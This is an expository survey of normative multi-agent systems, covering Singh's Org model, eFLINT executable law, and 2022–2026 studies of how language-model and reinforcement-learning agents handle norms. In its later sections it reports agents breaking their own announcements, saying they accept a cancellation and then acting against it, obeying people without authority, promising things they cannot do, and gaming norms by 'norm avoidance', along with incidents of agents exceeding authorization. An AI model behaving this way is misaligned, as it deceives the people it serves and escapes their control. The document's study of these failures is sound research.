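Singh's formulas used a single letter, G, for the context of a commitment, meaning the group that settles disputes. Anyone who wants to run an organisation on norms has to specify that group in detail, including who may join and what happens after a complaint. In 2009 Singh, Chopra and Desai proposed building business services around commitments. In the following years, researchers who had analysed norms began to write them as specifications for systems in which people, firms and software share resources.

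Singh's main case in *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems* (2013) was the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a thirty-year, $400 million American research project. Its planners expected thousands of participants, tens of thousands of physical resources such as underwater gliders, and possibly millions of datasets. The project would not own most of the shared resources. Singh proposed that the participants govern such a system themselves, as equals, while software tracks what they have agreed. Until then people had arranged such sharing "by phone call", which works for a few instruments but not for thousands of quick decisions.

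Singh also expected nearly all the project's technology to become obsolete within the thirty years. A norm such as "return a borrowed instrument within an hour of being asked" can outlast the program that carries the request, so he defined correct behaviour by norms, without prescribing procedures.

He calls a group with its norms an Org. The members are people, laboratories or other Orgs, and each member has a software agent that follows that member's private policies. A member joins by taking on a role, which brings norms with it. For example, a teacher who becomes an educator in a summer camp's Org gains access to the camp's datasets and the power to admit pupils, but has to respond when pupils ask for help.

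### Five types of norm

Every norm in Singh's 2013 model has a subject, an object, a context, an antecedent and a consequent. The norm applies to the subject and arises with respect to the object, and the context is the Org. The antecedent is the condition that brings the norm into force, and the consequent is the act or result the norm concerns. When a norm ends, its outcome depends on whether the antecedent and the consequent are true.

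| Type | Example | Satisfied if | Violated if | Who violates it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | A borrower commits to returning an instrument within an hour of a request. | the consequent holds | the antecedent holds but the consequent does not | the subject |
| Authorization | An owner authorizes a colleague to use an instrument from 7 to 9 p.m. | both hold | the consequent holds but the antecedent does not | the subject |
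| Prohibition | An owner prohibits a borrower from changing an instrument's firmware. | the antecedent holds but the consequent does not | both hold | the subject |
| Sanction | An owner would give a poor rating to a borrower who changes the firmware. | both hold | never | nobody |
| Power | An Org can admit a member by declaring it. | both hold | an attempt to use the power fails | the object, presumably |

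The subject of a sanction is the party that suffers it, and the subject of a power is the party that holds it. A power's antecedent includes the holder's declaration of the change. Singh does not state who violates a power when an attempt to use it fails, but the power's object is the party that conferred it.

He now follows Jones and Sergot's counts-as account of power, in which an attempt that meets all the conditions cannot fail. The entry in the table better fits his 1999 definition of a power as a promise by the group.

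An authorization in this model includes an implicit prohibition, since the colleague who uses the instrument at 10 p.m. violates it. This causes a problem when authorizations overlap. Suppose E authorizes P to buy a laptop that costs at most $1,000, and separately authorizes P to buy one that costs at most $1,000 or has the office manager's approval. If P buys M's $1,200 laptop with approval, the purchase satisfies the broader authorization but violates the narrower one. Singh disregards such violations by considering only the strongest norms of each type.

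*KONT* (Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh, 2017) uses the same form of norm but reverses who can violate an authorization, so a designer who mixes up the two versions will blame the wrong party. A hospital might authorize a physician to read a patient's record once the patient consents. If the patient consents and the physician cannot open the record, the hospital is at fault. This kind of authorization resembles von Wright's "right", though the ban on hindering binds only the party that grants the permission. In the laptop case, E would violate its own authorization by disabling P's card.

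### "Liability" and "privilege" in a broad sense

Singh sorts the two sides of each norm into liabilities, which are demands or burdens, and privileges, which are advantages. Hohfeld used both words much more narrowly, with "liability" meaning exposure to another party's power and "privilege" meaning a liberty. The last two columns translate Singh's table into Hohfeld's terms, for a norm that is in force.

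| Norm | Subject, in Singh's terms | Object, in Singh's terms | Subject, in Hohfeld's terms | Object, in Hohfeld's terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | liability | privilege | duty | claim |
| Authorization | privilege | liability | liberty | no-claim |
| Power | privilege | liability | power | liability |
| Prohibition | liability | privilege | duty not to act | claim |
| Sanction | liability | privilege | liability or no-claim | power or liberty |

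The last row depends on the penalty. Ejecting a member requires a power because it changes the norms between the parties, but an owner may need only a liberty to give a borrower a poor rating.

Singh's division makes it easy to show a newcomer what a role offers and what burdens it brings, but it obscures the difference between owing something and being exposed to a change. It can also mislead readers about who benefits. In his example, Yong has the power to publish a report by emailing a website and Zhang does not. If an Org prohibits publication, only Yong can violate the prohibition, and could do so with one careless email.

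### Instruments, laboratories and an algae bloom

In one of Singh's ocean cases, a researcher's instrument is used for science and teaching only 40% of the time. She joins an Org for amateur enthusiasts and lets its members use the instrument, except for any controls with which a beginner could damage it. After an oil spill, many other researchers suddenly ask to use it. As the owner, she has the power to withdraw the instrument, but she is authorized to do so only when nobody is using it. She can refuse new requests from enthusiasts at once, but must wait for current sessions to end.

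In another case, laboratories at Chesapeake Bay and Monterey Bay join a shared Org so that each can use the other's resources. Monterey learns that Chesapeake has hired a researcher with a reputation for publishing too early, and proposes that neither side publish joint results alone. The prohibition takes effect only if both agree. If they don't, Monterey may end the affiliation under the existing norms.

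Complaints pass through the same structure. If Ryzard, a Monterey user, misuses an instrument that belongs to Bejan at Chesapeake, Bejan complains to the Chesapeake Org, which forwards the complaint through the shared Org to Monterey. Monterey may then sanction Ryzard. If it does not, it risks being ejected from the shared Org.

One example involves a ban on publishing joint results. A severe algae bloom develops beneath the surface of Chesapeake Bay, and one researcher reports it to the press without the others' agreement. This violates the ban, but the Org imposes no penalty because the report was necessary to protect public health and safety.

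The model can represent this without rewriting the ban. An Org that declines to apply a sanction violates nothing, according to Singh's table. Members who want a guarantee need a separate commitment from the Org, for example to compensate them if another member breaks a commitment. The collaborators do rewrite the ban when they decide that each may send data to its research sponsor, and sending that data is then no longer a violation.

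An excuse can cover emergencies that nobody foresaw when writing the norms. But the researcher has to go to the press without knowing whether the Org will accept the excuse.

### Blocking acts inside the system

Singh uses both regimentation and sanctions, depending on where an act takes place. He uses authorizations for acts inside the Org's software, where a filter in each agent blocks any act the agent isn't authorized to do. Since one act can create further norms, the filter also checks everything that would follow from it. For example, Monterey's Org could not commit Ryzard to rebooting Alice's instrument unless Alice had authorized this.

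He uses prohibitions for acts outside the software. The Org cannot stop a member from posting data on another website, for example, so every prohibition needs a sanction.

Applied strictly, this division excludes one of Singh's own examples. An administrator has the power to create accounts but must not do so without the membership department's approval. If she creates one anyway, the account works until somebody revokes it, and she may face a sanction. But creating an account is an act inside the system, so under his design rule the filter would have blocked it. An organisation that wants staff to be able to act without prior approval and be held accountable afterwards has to leave some internal acts unfiltered.

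Singh evaluated the model by explaining how it could accommodate six changes to his ocean cases, such as the oil spill and the excuse for the algae report. This shows that the notation can express the cases he chose. He did not run an experiment, and the evaluation provides no evidence that members would make fewer mistakes or settle disputes faster.

*The Uses of Norms*, a chapter by Singh, Arrott and colleagues in the 2013 volume by Andrighetto and colleagues, reports a prototype agent built from a standard agent platform and a rule engine. The chapter describes its applications as early-stage research, and the observatory's developers were then only starting to introduce norms into its software.

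### Checking a specification

A program can check compliance with these norms from a log of events, as with the event calculus. *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems* (Singh, 2015), a conference presentation of the model, gives the example of a nurse who takes charge of a patient. If a serious enough cardiac event occurs within 180 minutes, the nurse is committed to the physician to perform CPR on the patient within five minutes. Software uses the definition of this commitment to generate database tables for the events and a query that finds which of these commitments have come into force.

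Norms may also conflict. In 2013 Singh required that nobody be prohibited from satisfying a commitment, but left methods for detecting conflicts to future work. The risk is greatest for members of several Orgs, because the designers of each Org can check only their own norms.

Kafalı and colleagues give a formal test. A specification is inconsistent if it prohibits an agent from doing something and, under conditions that imply those of the prohibition, also authorizes or commits the agent to do it. The test extends to overlapping conditions because every norm brings its weaker versions with it. Suppose a physician may operate with the patient's consent but must not operate at night. The authorization includes the narrower case "with consent and at night", which falls under the prohibition, so the two conflict. (The weaker versions have to exclude impossible conditions. Otherwise, permission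 to operate with consent would conflict with a ban on operating without it, through the case "with and without consent".)

A consistent specification can still fail when circumstances change. In another of their examples, a physician may read a patient's record if the patient consents, and the patient may consent at any time. In regular practice, the physician can get access. In an emergency where the patients are unconscious, they cannot consent, so nobody can open their records, even though the norms have not changed.

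Kafalı and colleagues therefore compare specifications separately for each mode of operation, on two measures. Liveness means that something good eventually happens or someone is held to account for the failure. Safety means that nothing bad happens without someone being held to account. If a hospital replaces its own login with a state-wide one, outside physicians can help in an emergency. This increases liveness without reducing safety, as long as these physicians must still be experts. Accepting physicians from abroad increases liveness further but reduces safety, because the hospital may be unable to hold them accountable.

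These definitions are weaker than the usual engineering ones, which allow no failures. They are realistic for autonomous agents, but a patient whose records have leaked may not agree that the system was safe just because the hospital knows who was responsible. Kafalı and colleagues report that heuristic measurements on an emergency healthcare application support their theory.

### Sanctions and who can apply them

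In Singh's 2013 model, sanctions are punishments. Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues (2016), in *Classifying Sanctions and Designing a Conceptual Sanctioning Process for Socio-Technical Systems*, argue that researchers had studied norms thoroughly but neglected sanctions. They define a sanction as a negative or positive reaction to violating or complying with an expectation, so a better rating for returning an instrument promptly is also a sanction. They classify sanctions by their features and model the sanctioning process, which they illustrate with trade in renewable energy.

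The ocean cases show why a designer might need these distinctions. An owner can lower a borrower's rating herself, but she can only ask the Org to eject him. Singh requires whoever applies a sanction to have the power and authorization to do so. A specification that lists ejection as a sanction is therefore incomplete unless it includes an Org empowered to eject.

In *Governing Agents on the Web*, Charpenay, Baldoni and colleagues (2023) represent a sanction as a power. In their simplified version of Spain's organ allocation system, a hospital must not accept an organ if it has already been offered a better match. When a hospital registers, the institution that oversees allocation acquires a conditional power to revoke the hospital's certificate. That power takes effect if the hospital violates the matching norm. Without the certificate, the hospital cannot confirm an offer and so cannot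 complete a transplant request.

The institution has to see the offers to know that a hospital passed over a better one. Hospitals may also supply false information to improve their chances, which a program that compares the recorded matches would not detect by itself. The penalty is also severe because it affects patients who have broken no rules.

### eFLINT and executable law

The members of an Org write their own norms, but a government office or a hospital also has to follow norms that legislators wrote in ordinary language. eFLINT, a programming language from the University of Amsterdam, is meant for both kinds of norms. Its name is short for "executable FLINT", and FLINT is a notation in which legal experts record their interpretation of a text. L. Thomas van Binsbergen, Christopher Esterhuyse and Tim Müller review eFLINT's development in *Reflections on the design, applications and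 implementations of the normative specification language*.

Their main example is an auction. In plain words, its central rules are:

- If a bidder raises a hand while an object is on display, this counts as placing the next bid.
- A bid is permitted only if it is higher than every earlier bid on the object.
- When the auctioneer ends the bidding, the highest bidder acquires a duty to the auctioneer to pay the price.
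- The bidder violates this duty if there is undue delay in payment.

In Hohfeld's terms, the auctioneer has a power over the bidders and, after using it, a claim to payment. Suppose a watch has a minimum price of 100 and each further bid adds 20. Alice, Bob, Alice, Chloe and Bob raise their hands in turn, and the auctioneer ends the bidding. The program concludes that Bob owes 180. (The explanation beside the code gives 140, which would be correct for steps of 10.)

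Since the language's third version, a forbidden act has always taken effect and counted as a violation. This suits the sale that P makes over E's limit, but it is risky as a default. If Alice sent the command to end the bidding just after her own bid, the program would record a violation and still make her the buyer. To prevent this, the designer has to make the command work only for auctioneers, or stop bidders from sending it.

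Van Binsbergen and colleagues list eleven applications, most of them prototypes. *Managing Administrative Law Cases using an Adaptable Model-driven Norm-enforcing Tool* (2025) describes one in which civil servants decide on relief from municipal taxes. The applicant supplies income, age and marital status, and the program works out which duties exist and which steps are possible. The buttons on the screen change when the rules change.

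Another application turns parts of the GDPR (the European Union's data protection law) and a medical consortium's agreement into rules about who can open which data. Not every project uses all of Hohfeld's concepts. The implementation in *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (2025), for example, does not use duties.

One application of eFLINT is in regular operation. A Dutch data exchange, released in October 2025 as part of an infrastructure ministry programme, uses it to check transactions against the exchange's own governance rules and part of the GDPR. The specification had 1,543 lines in April 2026. On four test scenarios with up to 49 steps, the version in use took 0.4 to 3.7 seconds. The older reference version took 15 to 19 seconds on the three scenarios for which *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the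 normative specification language* gives comparable times. The tests show that the program is fast enough for such cases, but not whether its legal conclusions are correct.

The three designers admit several limits:

- Legal experts without programming experience cannot easily use the language.
- Neither version can report the chain of rules that made a particular fact true, so an applicant who loses tax relief may not get a full explanation.
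- The language treats a prohibition as the absence of permission, so it cannot represent two authorities that disagree, or give one of them priority.
- Some sets of rules have no single answer. If a bidder becomes the auctioneer whenever there is no other auctioneer, nothing determines which bidder it will be. The older version picks one unpredictably, while the newer one shows that there are several answers.
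- When a change in the law changes what the program must record about a case, the designers have not yet shown how to convert the existing records.

### Who interprets the law?

The main objection to executable norms is that somebody must first translate the law into code, and many legal terms are open-textured, meaning that applying them takes judgement. The GDPR, for example, uses the phrase "undue delay" without giving a number of days. A programmer who enters "seven days" has made a legal decision, and the program will then apply it to every case as if it were law.

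The designers of eFLINT accept that interpreting a law and classifying the facts of a case are subjective. They want to automate only the next step, in which a program applies a fixed interpretation to agreed facts. They can leave "undue delay" undefined in the general rules and let each organisation add its own definition, as the medical consortium did for parts of the GDPR. They can also store several interpretations with links to the legal text, so people can see exactly where they disagree.

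The language also lets a designer mark a fact as open when nobody wants to define a term in advance. When the program needs that fact, it stops and requests the answer from outside. A civil servant could then decide whether a particular delay was undue. The faster version of the language, which the Dutch data exchange relies on, does not yet support open facts.

These replies answer the charge that formal rules must eliminate judgement. The rules still have to be translated into formal terms, which works much better for some than for others. Tax relief translates well because income and age are already numbers. The excuse for reporting the algae bloom does not, since it would be hard to list in advance everything that might count as necessary for public safety. A program can record the violation, but people have to judge the excuse.

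Checking the translation is also a problem, because the legal expert may be unable to read the final code. In the current process, software drafts the code from the legal text, the expert corrects the draft, and a programmer adds details that the text does not supply, such as which combinations of people and objects a rule covers. The designers would prefer the expert and the programmer to work on the same document, and they propose making future languages closer to ordinary legal writing. Until then, a lawyer can test the program on known cases but must rely on the programmer for cases that nobody has tried.

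## Norms among learning and language-model agents, 2022 to 2026

A programmer can read the rule for late payments in an eFLINT specification. An agent that runs on a language model has no such rule to read, because the model learned its conduct from large amounts of text and later training, much as a reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Owners have to test both kinds of agent to find out what they do.

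A test can measure one of four abilities. Suppose again that G requires buyers to confirm deliveries within two days:

1. **Recognition.** P notices that the rule applies to the parcel that has just arrived.
2. **Judgement.** P can tell from a record of events whether a buyer broke the rule.
3. **Compliance.** P confirms its own deliveries in time.
4. **Formation.** P and other agents settle on a rule that nobody gave them.

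Success at one need not carry over to the others. An agent that judges other buyers correctly may still forget its own parcels.

### Stories about queues and litter

Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, tested recognition and judgement in five models that accept text and images. They used five everyday norms: knocking before entering a room, not littering in a park, keeping one's place in a queue, being punctual, and offering a seat to the elderly. Each norm had six stories of about 100 words. In two, somebody obeys the norm, with or without praise. In three, somebody breaks it and meets with silence, gentle advice or a scolding. In the sixth, a bystander scolds the offender and punishes the other bystanders for not doing so. GPT-4o wrote the 30 stories and turned each into a four-panel comic strip.

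The models answered eight questions about each story and strip. The first two were about what the norm was and who it applied to. The other six were yes-or-no questions about whether somebody had obeyed or broken the norm and how others had reacted. Two of the researchers agreed on the correct answers.

| Model | Correct on text | Correct on images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.75% | 92.5% |
| Qwen-2.5VL | 97.5% | 85.4% |
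| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 76.7% |
| All five models | 95.3% | 83.6% |

The other two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Intern-VL3, together averaged about 94% on text and 82% on images.

Accuracy also varied with the type of story. With text and images combined, the median was 95.8% for violations, 90.6% for compliance, and 75% for stories in which bystanders are punished. Among the text stories, the models did best on knocking and littering. Among the comic strips, offering a seat seemed hardest, perhaps because the drawings showed it poorly. The models also had trouble recognizing praise in pictures and telling whether the violation came at the beginning of a strip.

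The text errors cluster on one question, whether anybody punishes those who fail to punish. The correct answer is "yes" in only five of the 30 stories, so a model that always answered "no" would score 83% on it. If the model also always answered "no" to the three questions about praise, advice and scolding, it would score 79% on the four together. A high average on these questions is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and the poor result on the sixth story is more informative.

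GPT-4o may have had an advantage on stories it had written. Chowdhury and colleagues checked this for the images by having another program draw the six littering strips, and GPT-4o still came first. They did not repeat the check for the text.

All five models are now old, and current ones may well make fewer mistakes. But even a perfect score would leave two abilities untested. The first is noticing a norm without being prompted. The question "What is the norm?" reveals that there is one to find, whereas P would have to notice G's confirmation rule while doing something else. The second is telling a forbidden act from a void one. The five norms are all familiar obligations and prohibitions, and none of the stories resembles the case of the priest who validly marries a couple against his church's orders.

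### Announcements that cost something to keep

Nobody in those stories offers the model anything for breaking a norm. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used six standard games from economics in which a model can gain by breaking one. In the Public Goods game, for example, each of five players has five tokens and chooses how many to put into a pool. The pool grows by half and the players share it equally. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 7.5 tokens. A player that announces five and contributes none ends up with 11 if the others keep their word.

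Nine models each saw a list of announcements, including one attributed to the model itself, and then chose an action in private. On average, they departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, with rates from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Models took opportunities to gain 72.9% of the time when this didn't harm the group, and 38.4% of the time when it did.

Some models may not have considered the announcement at all. In Public Goods, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B broke it in 83% of scenarios (five in six) at every group size. A player that always contributes nothing would break it at the same rate, since it keeps its word only when it has announced zero. Another model rated the explanations for 20,428 broken announcements and found that, for most of the nine models, the majority showed little or no awareness of breaking one. Qwen3-30B, however, kept every announcement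 in Public Goods.

These figures are weak evidence about promises, because the experimenters chose the announcements and told each model to maximise its payout. A model that went against its announcement to do so was following an instruction over a statement that someone else had attributed to it. In Singh's account, a debtor creates its own commitment, which none of these models had done.

In a second study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the agents wrote their own announcements. Groups of five played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round the agents planned privately, announced an action, heard the others' announcements and then acted. For each model, the table gives a low and a high rate of broken announcements in groups where all five agents ran on that model.

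| Model | Low rate | High rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (Weakest Link) | 61.9% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (Weakest Link) | 96.7% (Diner's Dilemma) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (Tragedy of the Commons) | 98.6% (El Farol Bar) |

In Weakest Link, the group's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort, so a player gains little by surprising the others. In the Diner's Dilemma, the players split a restaurant bill, which tempts each of them to order the expensive dish. Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round of that game, but only 6% in the second and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. GPT-5.2 broke more than 90% in every round.

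Agents that often break their announcements do not always cause harm. The Llama agents kept announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, so each earned an average payoff of 2.99. The GPT agents all ordered the expensive dish and earned 2.00.

In the settings where agents most often departed from what they had announced, their private plans had already described the deviation in more than 90% of cases. Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan may not reflect what produced the choice.

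It is also doubtful that these agents violated anything. The announcements were free and non-binding by design, and on Singh's account a message commits its sender only if the group treats it that way. The games had no rule about this, and in mixed groups some models treated announcements as binding signals while others treated them as cheap talk. The resulting differences in payoff appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. A marketplace whose agents run on different models would have the same trouble with quotes and offers unless its rules specify what each message counts as. That lesson should still apply to later models, but no single rate will, because the same model's rate depended so heavily on the game.

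### Who may cancel an agent's promise

*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test based directly on the theory of social commitments. An assistant serves a whole team in a shared chat. Alice asks it to book a room called Maple once the agenda is final, and it agrees. Later somebody tells it not to book the room. On Singh's account, only the creditor or the group can release a debtor. In this case, the assistant can be released by Alice, a colleague she has named to decide for her, or anyone the operator's policy authorizes. By default, a manager who outranks Alice cannot release it.

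The assistant can therefore make two mistakes. It can book the room after Alice has cancelled, or drop the booking because somebody without the power to cancel it told it to. The researchers measured both, because an agent can avoid the first simply by obeying every cancellation, and the second by ignoring every one.

The study had 1,440 episodes, which varied in who spoke, how directly, and how long the assistant had to remember the promise. The results came from 1,080 of them. In half, the assistant's instructions included a paragraph stating who may cancel.

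| Model | Carries out a cancelled promise, without the policy | With it | Drops a promise on the word of someone without the power, without the policy | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% | 62% | 18% | 13% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53% | 43% | 19% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 25% | 61% | 56% |
| gpt-6-luna | 21% | 49% | 58% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4% | 8% | 64% | 21% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 0% | 0% | 28% | 1% |

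The last two columns include promises that models simply forgot. Llama-3.1-8B dropped 64% of the promises that nobody had cancelled, so its 61% is not evidence of whom it obeys.

Qwen3.5-9B typically replied "Understood" to a cancellation and said it would not book the room, then booked it a few turns later when the agenda was final. The two strongest models hardly ever did this. Without the policy, however, Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-6.1-sol dropped the promise in 89% and 83% of runs after an ordinary colleague cancelled directly, mostly without asking Alice. With the policy, they usually asked Alice.

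Almost every model failed a different case, in which Alice cancels and a colleague then tells the assistant to go ahead after all. Without the policy, five of the six models acted on the colleague's word in 67% to 100% of runs. The sixth, gpt-6.1-sol, did so in 8%.

Wei and colleagues then supplied the missing information piece by piece. A note naming the person the assistant owed the promise to cut Qwen3.8-27B's rate of dropping promises without authorization from 64% to 10%. But the same note raised Gemma's rate of carrying out cancelled promises from 53% to 74%, because the note still listed the promise as open after Alice had cancelled it. When the note also recorded valid cancellations, that rate fell to 32%.

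Finally, the researchers let the models keep a ledger of their own promises. With the ledger but not the policy, Gemma almost stopped carrying out cancelled promises (4%), but it also recorded 84% of the invalid cancellations as valid and acted on them. The ledger and the policy worked best together. Adding the ledger to the policy raised gpt-6-luna's share of fully correct episodes from 49% to 83%.

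So the assistant needs a record of each commitment's state and a rule about who has the power to change it. Singh's operations and the event calculus programs kept the record and the rule separate from the start, and the experiment gives a practical reason to do the same when building a system around a language model.

The episodes are scripted office conversations in English, and most were run only once. The scoring also treats a colleague's cancellation as void when no policy exists, although in some offices colleagues routinely speak for each other. The researchers left the manager's direct and hinted cancellations out of the scores for this reason, which applies to colleagues too. Such differences in office practice do not excuse booking a room that Alice herself has cancelled.

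### Do correct answers predict conduct?

None of these studies tested both a model's answers about a norm and its conduct under that same norm. The closest comparison comes from Llama 4 Maverick, which two of them tested. It answered 92% of the questions about the text stories correctly, and broke between 10% and 99% of its announcements, depending on the game. Its knowledge of norms presumably did not change between games, so something else must explain the variation in how often it broke them. The comparison is loose, because littering has little in common with a non-binding announcement.

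The chat experiment provides better evidence. When Qwen3.5-9B acknowledges Alice's cancellation, it correctly states what it now owes, but in most runs it soon acts against that answer. Adding a sentence explaining that a promise belongs to the person who received it did not help. The model carried out 67% of cancelled promises without the sentence and 72% with it. The same sentence cut gpt-6.1-sol's unauthorized drops from 28% to 7%. Knowing the norm improves an agent's conduct when ignorance was the problem, but it does little for an agent that loses track of events, and perhaps little for one rewarded for breaking its word.

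An agent may also correctly say what it should do but lack the means to do it. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines assistants that promise to do things they have no tools for in their deployment. Such a promise is defective when the assistant makes it, unlike one that an agent could keep but breaks.

E should therefore test P on simulated purchases, including some that run for a long time and some in which the wrong person gives an order. A bad score on a questionnaire about norms can show that an agent is unsuitable, but a good score is not enough to approve it.

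### Names that nobody chose

The fourth ability, forming new norms, requires a group. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) uses a naming game. A program repeatedly picks two of 24 agents at random, and each chooses a name from the same ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last five rounds, and its instructions do not mention a population.

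All 24 agents nevertheless ended up using the same letter. Three of the four models did so within 15 population rounds, while the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed on a letter, as did groups choosing among all 26 letters.

In a version with only two names, Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent repeated its name 99.4% of the time after a successful first round and switched 97.3% of the time after a failed one. Each success makes a name slightly more common, which makes its next success more likely.

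Some names won much more often than others, though each should win about equally often if agents have no preference between them. At first, Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. By the third round, it chose M 56.3% of the time. The bias came from how agents reacted to their memories, so testing a single agent with an empty memory would not have revealed it. Agents that had failed with M and then with Q returned to M in 84.8% of cases, while those that had failed with Q and then with M returned to Q in only 45.1%.

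The researchers also tried to overturn an established name by adding committed agents that always used the other one. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which name the group had adopted. The 2% figure, a single agent, came from Llama 3 groups of 48. Llama 3.1 groups sometimes abandoned the weaker name without any committed agents. A similar experiment with people put the threshold at about 25%. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes the design of that experiment, in which ten groups faced committed bots making up 15% to 35% of each group.

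Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may recognise the game from their training data and reproduce its known outcome. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that no known outcome specifies which letter should win. When asked, every model they tested also described the game as having only two players. If the agents had followed the models' advice for two players and stuck to their first success, different pairs would have ended up with different names.

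The reply is convincing about the bias and the tipping points, which no one could predict for a particular model from a textbook. It is less important for agreement itself, since a much simpler program that repeats successes also reaches agreement. The exact thresholds varied so widely among these four models that they are unlikely to hold for current ones. Each group also contained only copies of one model, unlike the agents in an open marketplace.

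### Why a convention gives nobody a complaint

Flint Ashery and colleagues define a convention as the outcome that everyone expects when two or more actions would do equally well. Suppose every agent in a group has been saying M, and then one says Q. Its partner loses 50 points and may be surprised. But the agent never promised to say M, and no rule of the group required it to, so it has not violated any claim its partner had on it. The partner has at most some evidence for predicting the agent's next move.

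A promise is different because it gives its recipient the authority to demand that it be kept, as Wei and colleagues note from the philosophical literature. Singh's 1999 definition treats a convention as a commitment to the group, so by that definition the naming game produced no conventions.

The difference matters when agents deviate. If merchants on G merely tend to list laptops under "computers", a few that switch to "office equipment" have done nothing wrong and may start a new habit. If G has a rule requiring "computers", those merchants have violated it, and each still owes G a correct listing no matter how many others do the same.

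Once agents in the naming game agree on M, they also have no reason to deviate, because saying M is how they score points. Norms matter most when an agent would do better by breaking them, as in the Public Goods game. An experiment would show that models had formed a norm only if the agents treated a deviation as a wrong, for instance by demanding compensation or excusing it, even when doing so left them worse off.

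A habit can still become a norm. On Castelfranchi's view, the merchants' silence about what others expect could commit them, or G's operator could adopt their habit as a rule. Either step would entitle somebody to complain, which nobody in the naming game is entitled to do.

### Learning from punishment

Reinforcement learning agents can learn norms from each other's punishments. In 2022, Raphael Köster and colleagues trained agents to gather berries in a simulated world where one kind was poisonous. The poison took effect after a delay, so the agents had trouble connecting it with the berry. They learned to avoid the berry better when others punished them for eating it. Adding an arbitrary ban on a harmless berry improved the group's results further, because it gave agents more practice in punishing violations, which in turn helped them learn to comply.

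Unlike the normative agents in the hand-coded food simulation, these agents had to learn both to enforce the rule and to obey it. However, the experimenters chose which berries were taboo, so the agents did not create the norms they learned. The agents were also small networks trained from scratch. A language model has already learned from its training text that people punish rule-breakers, so it is unclear whether practising on a pointless rule would help it.

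Letting agents learn from penalties has the drawback that nobody can be sure what they have learned. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis from Luxembourg, combines learning with explicit reasoning about norms. In the system, called π-NoCCHIO, the agent plays Pinocchio and a set of advisors plays Jiminy Cricket:

1. Stakeholders, such as the user and the manufacturer, contribute norms and arguments about when each norm applies.
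2. In each situation, a reasoning program weighs these arguments. If the norm is a ban on speeding, one argument might defeat it because a passenger is seriously ill, and another might reinstate it because a doctor is already in the car.
3. The program determines whether the agent has violated a norm that applies.
4. The agent learns from these verdicts as well as from the reward for its task.

Alcaraz adds an algorithm that extracts the arguments from data, so that nobody has to write them all by hand, and compares the algorithm's accuracy with that of a standard classifier. The main tests use four versions of Taxi, a small simulated world for training a cab. They track both reward and violations as the agent learns, because an agent that never moved would commit no violations.

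The division of labour resembles the ledger and policy in the chat experiment. Both use an explicit record to do what learning does unreliably. People can also inspect the verdicts, though not the agent's reasons for acting. Small taxi worlds are poor evidence for systems that handle open-ended requests, and the advisors can apply only norms that somebody supplied or the algorithm found in the data.

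While building the system, Alcaraz noticed that an agent can game its norms without violating them, which he calls norm avoidance. Suppose E lets P exceed the $1,000 limit only when no cheaper laptop is in stock. If P earns more reward for better laptops, it may learn to wait until the cheap ones have sold out, and a monitor that only counts violations would not detect this.

Changing the circumstances so that a norm no longer applies can be unobjectionable, as when a physician obtains a patient's consent. Alcaraz's tests therefore vary whether the agent itself or something else defeated the norm, whether a fully compliant route was available, and whether the agent had another goal that required the change. The same late purchase would be innocent if P waited because E had told it to buy after the month's budget review. An observer could not tell the two cases apart from a log of P's orders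 alone.

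## Authority and ability in deployed AI agents, 2025 to 2026

A log of P's orders also leaves out everything P could have done but didn't. E asked only for a laptop, but P has E's card details, a browser and an email account, so it could also cancel E's other orders or write to E's customers. P can also lack a tool it needs. If E tells P to confirm every delivery by telephone but gives it no telephone, P has a duty it cannot meet.

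Several incidents in 2026 involved AI agents that went beyond what their operators had authorized. In *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability*, Marino, Sileno and colleagues (2026) look for mismatches between authority and ability in a system's design before it runs. They describe what agents can do separately from what norms empower or require them to do, then compare the two to find actions that agents can take without authority and actions that they are empowered or required to take but cannot.

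### A sale on consignment

Marino and colleagues describe abilities with a Petri net, a standard diagram for processes. The net has places, which hold tokens, and actions, which use up tokens and produce new ones. An action can happen when every place it draws on holds enough tokens. An agent is able to perform an action if the net assigns that action to the agent and the action can happen at that moment. Agents are autonomous, so an agent that is able to perform an action does not have to perform it.

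A list of the powers and duties in force accompanies the net. A policy specifies which entries each action adds or removes.

In their example, an owner, O, leaves goods with a broker, B, who has a mandate to sell them. B also has a creditor, C. The story is loosely based on a dispute over a Star Wars Lego collection, whose owner alleged that he got neither the goods back nor any money. Marino and colleagues simplify the law by assuming that C can seize the goods if B goes bankrupt.

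| Action | Who can do it | What it requires | Effect on powers and duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct B to sell | O | nothing, but it can happen only once | B gains a duty to sell. O's power to instruct ends. |
| Sell | B | O's instruction, an active mandate and the goods | B's duty to sell ends. |
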